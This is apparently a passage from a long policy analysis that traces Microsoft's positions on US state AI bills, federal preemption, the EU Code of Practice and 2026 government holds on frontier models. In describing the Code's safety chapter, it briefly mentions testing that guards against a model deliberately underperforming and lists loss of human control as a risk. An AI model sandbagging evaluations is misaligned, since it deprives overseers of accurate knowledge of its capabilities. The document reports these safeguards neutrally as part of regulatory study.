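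Microsoft again appears on neither list, and no public statement by it for or against SB 53 is known. BSA's letter again names Microsoft as a member. Anthropic registered its support, arguing that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other developers, including Microsoft, already did. Anthropic presumably named Microsoft because it had published its Frontier Governance Framework that February.

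That makes Microsoft's silence more interesting than it was in 2024. A law requiring companies to publish and follow their own safety plans would have placed little burden on Microsoft while binding the less careful competitors it had worried about in 2023. The self-interest reading would therefore predict support for SB 53, as it would for AB 3211. Perhaps Microsoft disliked the fines or the precedent, or saw no reason to spend effort on a bill that was likely to pass anyway. Nothing on record favours one of these explanations over the others.

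Three other associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, argued that SB 53 should apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, since a small company can build a dangerous model. That position was closer than SB 53 to Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal, which covered any developer above the threshold, whatever its size. The associations also wanted lighter penalties and more time to correct mistakes, so their letter was not a call for stricter regulation overall.

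### New York and the 2026 proposals

The RAISE Act began as a stronger bill than SB 53. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to have a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had a similar rule on dangerous releases. The RAISE Act did not require a licence or make cloud companies check their customers.

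Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to change it, and the legislature passed the changes in 2026. They replaced much of the text with transparency duties modelled on SB 53 and removed the ban on dangerous releases. New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports and added an office for frontier developers within its Department of Financial Services. The office is a small step towards the new regulator Microsoft wanted in 2023, but it cannot approve or refuse a model. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

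Microsoft has no known public position on either version of the RAISE Act. BSA's California letters can't substitute for one because they concern different bills.

There is also no known Microsoft letter on either of two California proposals for independent checks on AI. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules meant to keep them independent. A letter on either bill would help show Microsoft's views on two questions it left open in 2023: how outside testers should be chosen, and how liable developers should be after passing an official check.

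### A federal licence and a state law

Microsoft's defenders can say that it asked for one national regulator and never for state laws. BSA argued similarly on SB 53, saying that a single national law would be most effective, though it accepted that states were taking the lead as they had on privacy. The concern has some substance, since a developer that suffers a serious incident today may face different deadlines in California and New York and have to report to two offices.

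Someone who favours licensing might also have good reason to dislike SB 1047 in particular. The bill left developers to judge for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and a court might disagree after a disaster. Microsoft could sincerely have preferred licensing because, although it is stricter, developers learn in advance whether a risk is acceptable.

The argument that state bills would create a patchwork of laws was weak in 2024, though, because SB 1047 would have been the first American law of its kind. It would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, wherever the developer was based. Congress had not acted, which left states "in the driver's seat", as Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) put it. Wiener told start-up founders that he had no confidence the federal government would regulate AI, and it did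 not do so in the next two years. Anyone who thought frontier models needed binding rules had to weigh an imperfect state law against no law.

The defence was harder to make for SB 53. It dropped the liability provisions and lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, so a developer need not follow two sets of incident-reporting rules if Congress acts. The law also prevents California's cities and counties from adding their own rules. Anthropic said it preferred a federal standard but supported the bill. Microsoft could have done the same without giving up anything it had asked for in 2023.

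This evidence does not show that Microsoft's silence meant opposition. The clearest sign of retreat would be a statement rejecting a duty that Microsoft itself had proposed, and no such statement is known. But a general objection to state laws does not explain the silence well, because Microsoft supported AB 3211, a state bill, even though other states could have written different labelling rules.

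## The 2025 moratorium and federal preemption of state laws

Microsoft has no known position on the frontier bills in California and New York, but in June 2025 its top lobbyist, Fred Humphries, said the company supported federal preemption of state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. Congress was considering the moratorium on enforcing such laws at the time, but had no federal safety law ready to replace them.

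### What the moratorium would have done

The moratorium began as a clause in the Republicans' 2025 budget bill. Fortune (2025) reported that House Republicans surprised tech-industry watchers and outraged state governments when they added it in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The clause would have barred state and local governments for a decade from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems".

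The moratorium had a few exceptions, including one for "generally applicable" laws, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, because fraud law applies to everyone, but it could not have enforced a law written specifically for AI developers. If it had passed, the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 and New York from enforcing its RAISE Act. The phrase "automated decision systems" also covered software that sorts job applicants, which has little to do with frontier models.

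The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by a single vote. Senate Republicans planned to pass it with a simple majority, under a procedure that excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would have had trouble qualifying, so Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee made it a condition of federal broadband money. A state that could afford to give up the money could then keep enforcing its AI laws.

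At the end of June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. They agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on matters such as child safety and a person's likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* concluded that the changes didn't seem to do what Blackburn wanted. She abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost.

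### Two kinds of preemption

Federal law can keep states out of a field with or without setting a federal standard in their place, and aviation has examples of both. In aircraft certification, a federal standard replaces any state one. But the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while also cutting federal regulation of them. Congress deliberately left this gap because it wanted competition to shape them instead.

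Microsoft's 2023 proposal is consistent only with preemption that replaces state rules with federal ones, because Smith's comparison with aircraft certification assumed a federal certifier. The moratorium would have removed the state rules without creating any federal duty for frontier developers. The blogger Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, called it preemption "without replacement", and the newsletter AI Frontiers described it as "a prohibition, not preemption". The moratorium was also much broader than the airline law. The Institute for Law & AI compares it to a ban on every state law that regulates airplanes.

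There is a serious case for national rules on frontier models in particular. A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country. The Carnegie Endowment found that the argument for federal regulation was strongest for model development, where the federal government is building expertise that states lack. It suggested that Congress start with national security risks and perhaps transparency, but thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now.

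The claim that state laws conflict is weaker. AI Frontiers knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. Following several sets of rules costs money, especially for small firms. That is a reason to harmonise the rules, but it doesn't by itself justify having none.

In practice, the two kinds of preemption can have much the same effect. Congress could replace fifty state laws with one federal law that only encourages companies to follow voluntary standards, which would leave frontier developers with no more binding duties than under the moratorium. How a preemption proposal compares with the 2023 elements therefore depends on what developers would still be required to do after it passed.

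### Smith's answer to Cruz

At the Senate hearing of 8 May 2025, two weeks before the House vote, Smith was more direct than in his written testimony, according to the official U.S. Senate record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman answered "disastrous". Cruz gave SB 1047 as an example of states imitating Europe, although that bill did not require a licence.

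Smith agreed. He added that the country had to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements including at state levels", because they would slow innovation.

Like Altman, Smith turned against prior approval in his testimony. His word "including" shows that he was warning against federal preapproval too, so a preference for federal over state law can't explain his answer. Microsoft itself had proposed the duty he was opposing, which makes his answer the strongest evidence up to that point that the company had retreated from its proposal.

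It is still only one sentence, in reply to a leading question about a heavy-handed version of the idea, and "very careful" does not mean "never". But Smith is an experienced witness, and he could have said in that answer that a few frontier models were an exception, which had been the whole point of the 2023 proposal. He did not.

The politics had also changed a lot since 2023. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said immediately afterwards that he didn't think anybody, even on his side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval. Strict rules had hardly any support at the hearing, and no such bill was about to pass, so Smith's answer looks more like going along with the chairman than retreating from a real threat.

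Later in the hearing, Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, asked whether other countries would set their own standards if the United States set none. Smith called this the lesson of privacy law. The United States never passed a national privacy law, Europe passed two, and most American companies of any size now apply practices across the United States that comply with European law. A country that wants to influence the rest of the world "must do something", he said. He suggested building support for Cruz's idea of "a lightweight approach".

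By that reasoning, the moratorium was a bad policy for Microsoft because it would have stopped California and New York from regulating AI while leaving the EU's AI Act as the main binding law for frontier developers, including American ones. Smith also told Young that exporting American AI would require "a set of laws or regulations" that other countries could recognise. He had made a similar proposal in 2023, for mutual recognition of safety evaluations.

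Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, then raised the problem of a patchwork of state laws. Altman told her that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult and that he wanted one light federal framework. She asked whether anyone disagreed with his assessment of a patchwork, and no one did. Smith's silence is weak evidence of his views, since a supporter of strict federal licensing might also dislike a patchwork.

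### What a federal standard might have contained

In written answers after the hearing, Smith told Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that there was "a dearth of consensus reference points" for identifying the most likely AI risks and measuring them reliably. He wanted NIST to work on this, for instance by checking whether evaluations were scientifically valid. When Jacky Rosen, a Democrat from Nevada, asked about voluntary cybersecurity standards for large or high-risk models, he called them a valuable step towards trust. He told Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, that "thoughtful, risk-based guardrails" were necessary, but did not say in that answer which ones Congress should enact.

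His answer on privacy was much more definite. He wrote that Microsoft had been asking Congress for a comprehensive federal privacy law since 2005, and he promised to work with Cantwell on one. He cited an industry estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. He also argued that stronger privacy protection would help innovation because consumers would trust companies with their data.

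Microsoft's position on privacy is an example of the first kind of preemption, since the company both complains about the patchwork of state laws and asks for a binding federal law. In his 2025 remarks on AI, Smith made the same complaint and called in general terms for federal action, but the specific measures he described were mostly standards and research. If Congress had replaced state laws with those measures, frontier developers would have had far fewer duties than Microsoft proposed in 2023, and possibly fewer than SB 53 later imposed.

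### The reports of lobbying

In June 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the effort, reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to enact the ten-year moratorium. The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* repeated the claim a few days later but credited the Financial Times, so it is not independent evidence.

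The Financial Times also reported on INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and communications companies whose members include all four. Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, openly argued for the moratorium on the members' behalf. This is good evidence that an association to which Microsoft belonged supported the moratorium. The evidence that Microsoft lobbied for it separately is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people. "Acting for" Microsoft could mean the company's own lobbyists, an outside firm, or INCOMPAS itself.

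On 26 June, BSA (2025), another of Microsoft's associations, described the proposed pause as an attempt to prevent a "worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. It did not ask senators to vote either way, and said it supported "clear and consistent national standards" that would strengthen AI security and public trust. INCOMPAS was pressing for the moratorium while BSA was careful not to endorse it, so it is hard to treat the associations' positions as Microsoft's own.

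Microsoft was also less visible than some of the moratorium's other reported supporters. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described powerful Silicon Valley leaders backing it and began with Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril. Obsolete named Andreessen Horowitz and Meta as the most aggressive actors. A later review, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, listed Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of state AI regulation, although Microsoft was among the big spenders in its headline. None of this contradicts the Financial Times, because a company that prefers to lobby quietly would also be less visible in such coverage.

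### Horvitz and the company's reply

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, seemed at first to disagree with the company about the moratorium. The Guardian originally reported in its headline that he had warned Trump's plan to ban state regulation would "hold us back". On 24 June 2025 the newspaper changed the headline and the text because it had summarised him incorrectly.

At a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Horvitz urged scientists to talk to government agencies that might be saying "no regulation, this is going to hold us back". The corrected account attributes this worry to opponents of regulation, with whom Horvitz disagreed. He said that guidance, regulation and controls were part of advancing the field, and that regulation could "speed us up done properly". The corrected account omits his statement, quoted in the first version,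 that bans on regulation "could be at odds with making good progress".

Horvitz was clearly defending regulation while the Senate was considering a ban on state regulation, and his listeners could have connected the two. But his remarks in the corrected article do not mention the states or specify which level of government should regulate. Someone who wanted a strong federal law and no state laws could have made the same speech, so his remarks are poor evidence of a split within Microsoft over preemption. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reported a similar appeal that February.

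The Guardian's correction also added a reply from Microsoft, which had originally declined to comment. Humphries said the country could not afford "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". "We support federal preemption on frontier models and their security and safety", he said, but he left room for states to act where they have traditionally had authority.

This is Microsoft's clearest statement on preemption, and a named executive made it a week before the Senate vote. Humphries spoke only about frontier models, whereas the moratorium covered almost every kind of AI, including hiring and lending software, where states have long protected workers and consumers. Anyone who consistently held his position would have asked the Senate to narrow the moratorium considerably.

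Humphries did not say what federal rule should replace the state ones, or that preemption should wait until there was one. A moratorium limited to frontier safety, his subject, would have been narrower, but it would have left a gap in the area where Microsoft had asked for the strictest rules in 2023. He neither endorsed the moratorium by name nor denied the report that Microsoft was lobbying for it.

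His statement helps explain why Microsoft supported California's labelling bill but took no public side on its frontier bills. Labelling is close to ordinary consumer protection, which states have always handled, whereas SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt with the safety of frontier models. If Microsoft already made this distinction in 2024, its record in California is fairly consistent. That also makes it more likely that Microsoft had some unstated objection to SB 53, even if only that a state was passing it.

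### The December 2025 order

Efforts to block state AI laws resumed within months. Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025) recounts that the press reported on 17 November 2025 that House Republican leaders were again considering preemption, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, and that Trump backed the idea the next day. A draft executive order with a similar aim leaked on 20 November. Opposition, including from some Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Congress again failed to act, and Trump signed the order on 11 December, as DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reported.

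Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) explains that only Congress can preempt state laws, so the order relied on existing presidential powers. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband money, which revived the funding condition from the Senate's version of the moratorium. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

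The FCC's part of the order came closest to replacing state rules with a federal one. Depending on its content, a disclosure standard could have done nationally roughly what SB 53 does in California. But the FCC could not start until the Commerce Department had published its review of state laws. By June 2026 the review was still overdue, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), while the Justice Department had set up its task force on 9 January to challenge state laws in court.

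Microsoft has made no known public comment on the order. It had strong reasons to be careful, because the administration that issued the order also controlled Microsoft's export licences, and the president had taken up the issue personally. Its silence is therefore weak evidence of whether it supported or opposed the order.

### The alliance's principle and the White House framework

Two proposals from January 2026 show how supporters of preemption differ over the gap before federal rules exist. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which a group of organisations sent to Congress on 28 January, asks for a limited period of preemption "while a durable national framework is developed". Preemption would begin before Congress had written the federal rules, and the risk is that Congress would never write them. State laws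 are one of the industry's main reasons to accept a federal compromise, and a pause would remove that pressure just as the bargaining began.

That month, BSA proposed a rule that guards against this. Federal law would displace state law only on the issues that the federal law addresses. If Congress required frontier developers to publish safety plans, for example, its law would override California's rules on safety plans but not state laws on subjects that Congress had not addressed.

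BSA's principle fits the 2023 proposal much better than the moratorium does. A federal licensing law would address frontier models in detail, so states would have no reason to license them as well. But the principle's effect depends largely on what counts as addressing an issue. A federal law that asked companies to test their models voluntarily would arguably address testing, and could then override a state law that required it. The principle prevents accidental gaps in regulation, but Congress could still create one by passing a weak law.

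The principle is also evidence of BSA's view, not necessarily Microsoft's. Humphries had also left room for the states six months earlier, but did not make preemption depend on a federal rule. A Microsoft statement adopting BSA's condition would be good evidence that the company did not want a regulatory gap.

In March 2026 the White House published its own framework for federal AI legislation. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws and rejected the creation of a new federal AI regulator, which was the first element of Microsoft's 2023 proposal. Supporting preemption while objecting to the lack of a new regulator would have been consistent with that proposal, but Microsoft is not known to have done either publicly.

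The framework would create no new agency and would leave AI to existing ones, which is close to what Google preferred in 2023. Existing agencies could enforce some frontier rules if Congress gave them the power. But rejecting a new regulator makes licensing much less likely, because licensing needs an office with the staff and authority to judge models before release.

Smith came closest to criticising this approach in July 2026, when he told Nolan that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs", referring to the use of export controls to take an Anthropic model off the market. He said businesses can't plan without rules. These remarks suggest that he doesn't want a permanent gap in federal rules, but he did not mention the states in the interview, and he was speaking a year after the moratorium failed, when the federal government had begun to intervene without clear rules.

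### Did Microsoft want a gap?

Microsoft most likely preferred a light federal standard but was willing to accept preemption without one. Smith's argument to Young is good evidence of the preference, because he explained why doing nothing would hurt American companies. It is less certain that Microsoft would have accepted preemption alone. The evidence for this is the Financial Times report and Humphries's statement. He made the statement in a week when the moratorium was the only preemption measure before the Senate, and he attached no condition about a federal replacement.

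The best evidence of what Microsoft wanted would be the text its lobbyists gave to Senate offices in June 2025. If they asked for the moratorium as it stood, or for a version limited to frontier models with no federal duties attached, Microsoft was asking for a regulatory gap, whatever it hoped Congress would do later. If they asked senators to delay preemption until a federal standard was in force, the Financial Times report would be misleading about the company. Records from INCOMPAS would also help if they showed whether Microsoft supported the association's campaign, argued against it or stayed out.

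Microsoft's priorities could also become clearer if Congress considered two bills, one that banned state frontier AI laws without replacing them and one that replaced them with mandatory testing. If Microsoft supported only the second, that would fit the reading that its position has not changed since 2023. If it supported the first, or both equally, that would suggest it cared more about removing the state laws than about what replaced them.

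## Signing the EU Code of Practice

The EU began regulating frontier models while Congress argued over whether states could. Since 2 August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had duties under the AI Act. Just before these duties took effect, Microsoft signed the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting them. The Code's safety duties are more detailed than anything Microsoft has publicly supported in the United States since 2023.

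### What Microsoft told Europe in 2023

Smith took the licensing proposal to Brussels on 29 June 2023, five weeks after Microsoft published it. The European Parliament had voted on its version of the AI Act that month and was negotiating the final text with national governments. Smith's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* backed much of the draft. The draft required developers of high-risk systems, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as hiring or power supply, to test them, reduce their risks and monitor them after release. "We fully support this", Smith wrote, and promised that Microsoft would test all its AI systems before release without waiting for the law.

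For frontier models, Smith wanted obligations on "a defined class of highly capable foundation models" and on the data centres behind them. He also recommended customer checks, which he noted the draft did not expressly require. He mentioned licences for models only near the end, as one element of a voluntary code for the G7 countries, whose governments would write it into their own systems. He did not ask EU legislators to put a licence into the AI Act. A month earlier in Washington, he had said more bluntly, "We should have licensing in place", according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*.

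Microsoft therefore pressed harder for licensing in the United States, where there was no bill, than in Europe, where a binding law was close to passing. This is what one would expect on the retreat reading. An innocent explanation is that neither Parliament nor the governments had proposed a licence for models, and adding one so late would have been difficult. Smith may also have thought a G7 code was a quicker way to get licensing in several countries at once.

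Press reports suggest that Microsoft had earlier tried to keep the duties on model developers light. Nine days before Smith's speech, *Time* reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied EU officials to reduce the burden on large AI providers. It said both companies had argued that the strictest duties should apply to whoever puts AI to a high-risk use, rather than whoever builds a general-purpose system. Foo, covering the speech for Reuters, wrote that suggestions from big technology companies could weaken some of the rules' impact.

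The reported lobbying and Smith's post do not directly contradict each other, because a company can oppose treating every general-purpose model as high-risk and still accept duties for the few most capable ones. But Parliament's text placed duties on developers of foundation models generally, so Smith's call for binding rules on a "defined class" was also a call for narrower rules. The final Act sets basic documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models and reserves its safety duties for those with systemic risk.

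### What a company gains by signing

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail about how, so the EU Code supplies it. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in July 2024 and drew more than 1,600 written submissions. The Code came out on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, only the few companies with the most advanced models need the safety and security chapter.

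The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" beyond those in the Act. A company that signs agrees to use the Code to comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then mainly checks whether the company follows the Code, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

Companies that don't sign have to work out their own way to comply with the Act and report it to the AI Office. The European Commission expects them to explain how their measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that they may get more requests for information and access to their models. The law firm Bristows says the Commission may treat a signature as a reason to reduce a fine. A signatory can withdraw at any time. For a large company that already has a safety team, signing would probably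 cost less than not signing.

### The safety chapter step by step

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a written framework. In it, the developer divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. The developer also estimates when one of its models will go beyond the highest tier reached so far. It must have the framework ready at least two weeks before the model's release, give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review the framework at least once a year.

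The developer then assesses the model itself and must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework did not cover manipulation.

Staff run quick tests at set points during the model's development and a full assessment before release. They have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a malicious user could, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They also require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, similar to Microsoft's 2023 request that developers look for "breakthrough" capabilities.

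Independent outside experts must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the experts and explains its choice to the AI Office. Microsoft left open in 2023 who would choose them, and letting the developer do so is the most convenient option for developers.

The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. It explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which includes the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter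 version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and gives outside evaluators free access to it, usually including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

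### Where the EU rules fall short of the 2023 proposal

| 2023 element | EU Code's safety chapter and the AI Act |
|---|---|
| New regulator | The AI Office, which supervises developers but does not license them |
| Threshold | Capabilities in the legal definition, with 10²⁵ operations as a presumption |
| Notice of training runs | Notice once a model meets the threshold or the developer knows it will |
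| Risk assessments | Required, with four named dangers and a search for others |
| Internal and external testing | Both required, with two exceptions for outside testing |
| Licence for models | None; the developer decides |
| Licensed data centres with customer checks | None, though developers must protect unreleased models from theft |
| Monitoring and information sharing | Required |
| Safety brakes for infrastructure | None in the chapter; separate rules cover high-risk systems |

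The EU rules cover more of the 2023 proposal than SB 53 does. They also include the move from compute towards capabilities that Microsoft wanted. A statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the chapter was written on the assumption that only about five to 15 companies would be subject to it. The statement warns that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years and urges the Commission to update the threshold or consider capabilities.

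The EU does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, but developers do not have to wait for it to do either. If the AI Office is short of staff, a new model goes on sale without an official review. Under the system Smith described to Ossoff in 2023, the model would have stayed off the market until someone had certified it.

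Smith warned Cruz against preapproval in May 2025. The EU does not require preapproval for frontier models, so Microsoft could sign the Code without contradicting him. For the same reason, the signature does not mean he supports licensing again.

### Smith's reasons for signing

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, Smith told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." He said that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and that it welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

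Smith's reasons concerned Microsoft's relationship with its regulator. He did not argue that outside testing or incident reports would make AI safer, though he may not have had the chance in a short interview. Signing has since brought more of the engagement he wanted, because signatories can now discuss how to apply the Code in a joint taskforce chaired by the AI Office.

On 1 August, Kroet (2025) reported that Microsoft was among the first 26 signatories. The Commission lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter, but lists no such limit for Microsoft.

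Signing carried some political risk. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, which left Microsoft little exposed. In 2023, Google had preferred to leave frontier models to existing regulators, while Microsoft had proposed licensing. Since companies with such different views signed the same document, a signature reveals little about any one company's views on regulation.

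The safety chapter also required less of Microsoft in 2025 than it does now. Microsoft's most capable products then ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had signed the code for those models itself. Microsoft has since built MAI-Base-2, which may well exceed the EU's threshold. If it does, Microsoft must carry out the full assessment for models based on MAI-Base-2 that it offers in Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

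The AI Office spent the first year helping signatories comply. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, which now takes in roughly $90 billion a quarter, 3% is about $10 billion.

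The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was one of them.

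It remains unclear how far the AI Office's new powers let it check what developers tell it. In an open letter, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Microsoft's 2023 proposal would have partly addressed this problem, because a licensed data centre could report a training run independently of the developer.

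The EU also changed the Act that summer through a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The package left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes, but delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 for many uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Those rules also cover AI that helps run power, water and traffic systems, so the EU has postponed the part of its law closest to Microsoft's proposed safety brakes.

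The package also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built by the same developer as their underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A Copilot assistant based on Microsoft's own model would qualify, but one based on an OpenAI model probably would not. As Microsoft replaces OpenAI's models with its own, it will therefore deal more with the AI Office and less with national authorities.

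Microsoft's attitude to delaying the AI Act is harder to establish than its attitude to the Code. Smith did not ask for a delay in the remarks Reuters published in July 2025, when a group of European companies was calling for a two-year pause. But the Commission had not yet proposed the omnibus, and later deadlines for high-risk systems would suit a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals. A Microsoft submission on the omnibus would be much better evidence. In June 2023 Smith wanted work on safety brakes for critical infrastructure to begin before the Act came into force. If Microsoft later asked to postpone the rules for those systems, it would have backed away from one of its own proposals. Asking for more time for hiring software would be different, because the 2023 plan left most applications to existing law.

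The Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial details. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework before the Code existed, so it does not show what signing changed. A later version would show this if it added manipulation to the risks it covers and described Microsoft's reports to the AI Office.

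### Acceptance or cheap compliance?

Everything Microsoft did in July and August 2025 is consistent with choosing the least burdensome way to comply. The Act already applied, the Code offered lighter supervision, and Smith gave practical reasons. His June 2023 post is better evidence that Microsoft accepts binding duties, because it asked for obligations on powerful models before legislators had agreed on them. But he wanted those obligations to cover few models, and he did not include the licensing proposal in his advice on the Act.

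Microsoft's main competitors also sell in Europe and face the same law, so a wish to make them share its European costs would explain little. Signing does make Microsoft's silence on SB 53 more puzzling, because a company preparing to follow the EU Code would have had little extra work to do under California's lighter law.

Better evidence of acceptance would be a request from Microsoft to Congress for mandatory outside testing and incident reports on the European model.

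The Commission's next review of the Code, due by July 2027, will be another test of Microsoft's position. Asking for a higher compute threshold would not prove that Microsoft wanted to avoid the Code's safety obligations, since the safety chapter's drafters had also asked the Commission to consider one. Microsoft would reveal more by proposing a threshold that still covered its own best models, or by opposing one that did.

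The Code's first draft proposed that developers notify the EU two weeks before they began training a model with systemic risk, The Decoder reported. Microsoft had asked for almost exactly this advance notice in 2023, but the final text omitted it. The comments on the first draft may already contain the most useful evidence of whether Microsoft defended the proposal or helped to remove it. Defending it would mean Microsoft was still arguing for a stricter law than it had to accept, while helping to remove it would mean Microsoft signed a Code that it had first made weaker than its own plan.

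## The renewed call for government checks before release in 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It did this without an AI law, and before the EU could enforce its own rules for frontier models in August. Microsoft president Brad Smith had warned senators against preapproval in 2025. In July 2026 he said that frontier models need an assessment before release, and by October he was talking about government sign-off.

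### Holding back models without a law

In the same month, an executive order set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. Nolan reported that the order explicitly avoided a formal licensing system, under which developers would have needed government approval.

The government soon went beyond the voluntary process. Smith said officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and the company refused. The Commerce Department then used export-control law, which normally restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Politicians in Europe and Canada concluded that Washington could cut off their access at will. Smith thought they had misread the decision, because the aim was to remove the model for everyone, and Anthropic did withdraw it in the United States too. Legal experts doubted the decision would have survived in court, since Congress never designed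 export controls for a model that customers everywhere use over the internet.

Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to hold back the public launch of GPT-5.6 and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions had eased by early July. The government had published no standard for either decision and had not disclosed how a company became a "trusted partner" or which models it would vet next. Critics told *Fortune* that this looked like a licensing regime without legislation. In September the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, according to Constantin.

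The government was using the main power that Microsoft wanted to give a regulator in 2023, the power to keep a model off the market. But almost none of the rest of Microsoft's plan was in place. Developers had no threshold for determining whether a model would face review and no list of tests it had to pass.

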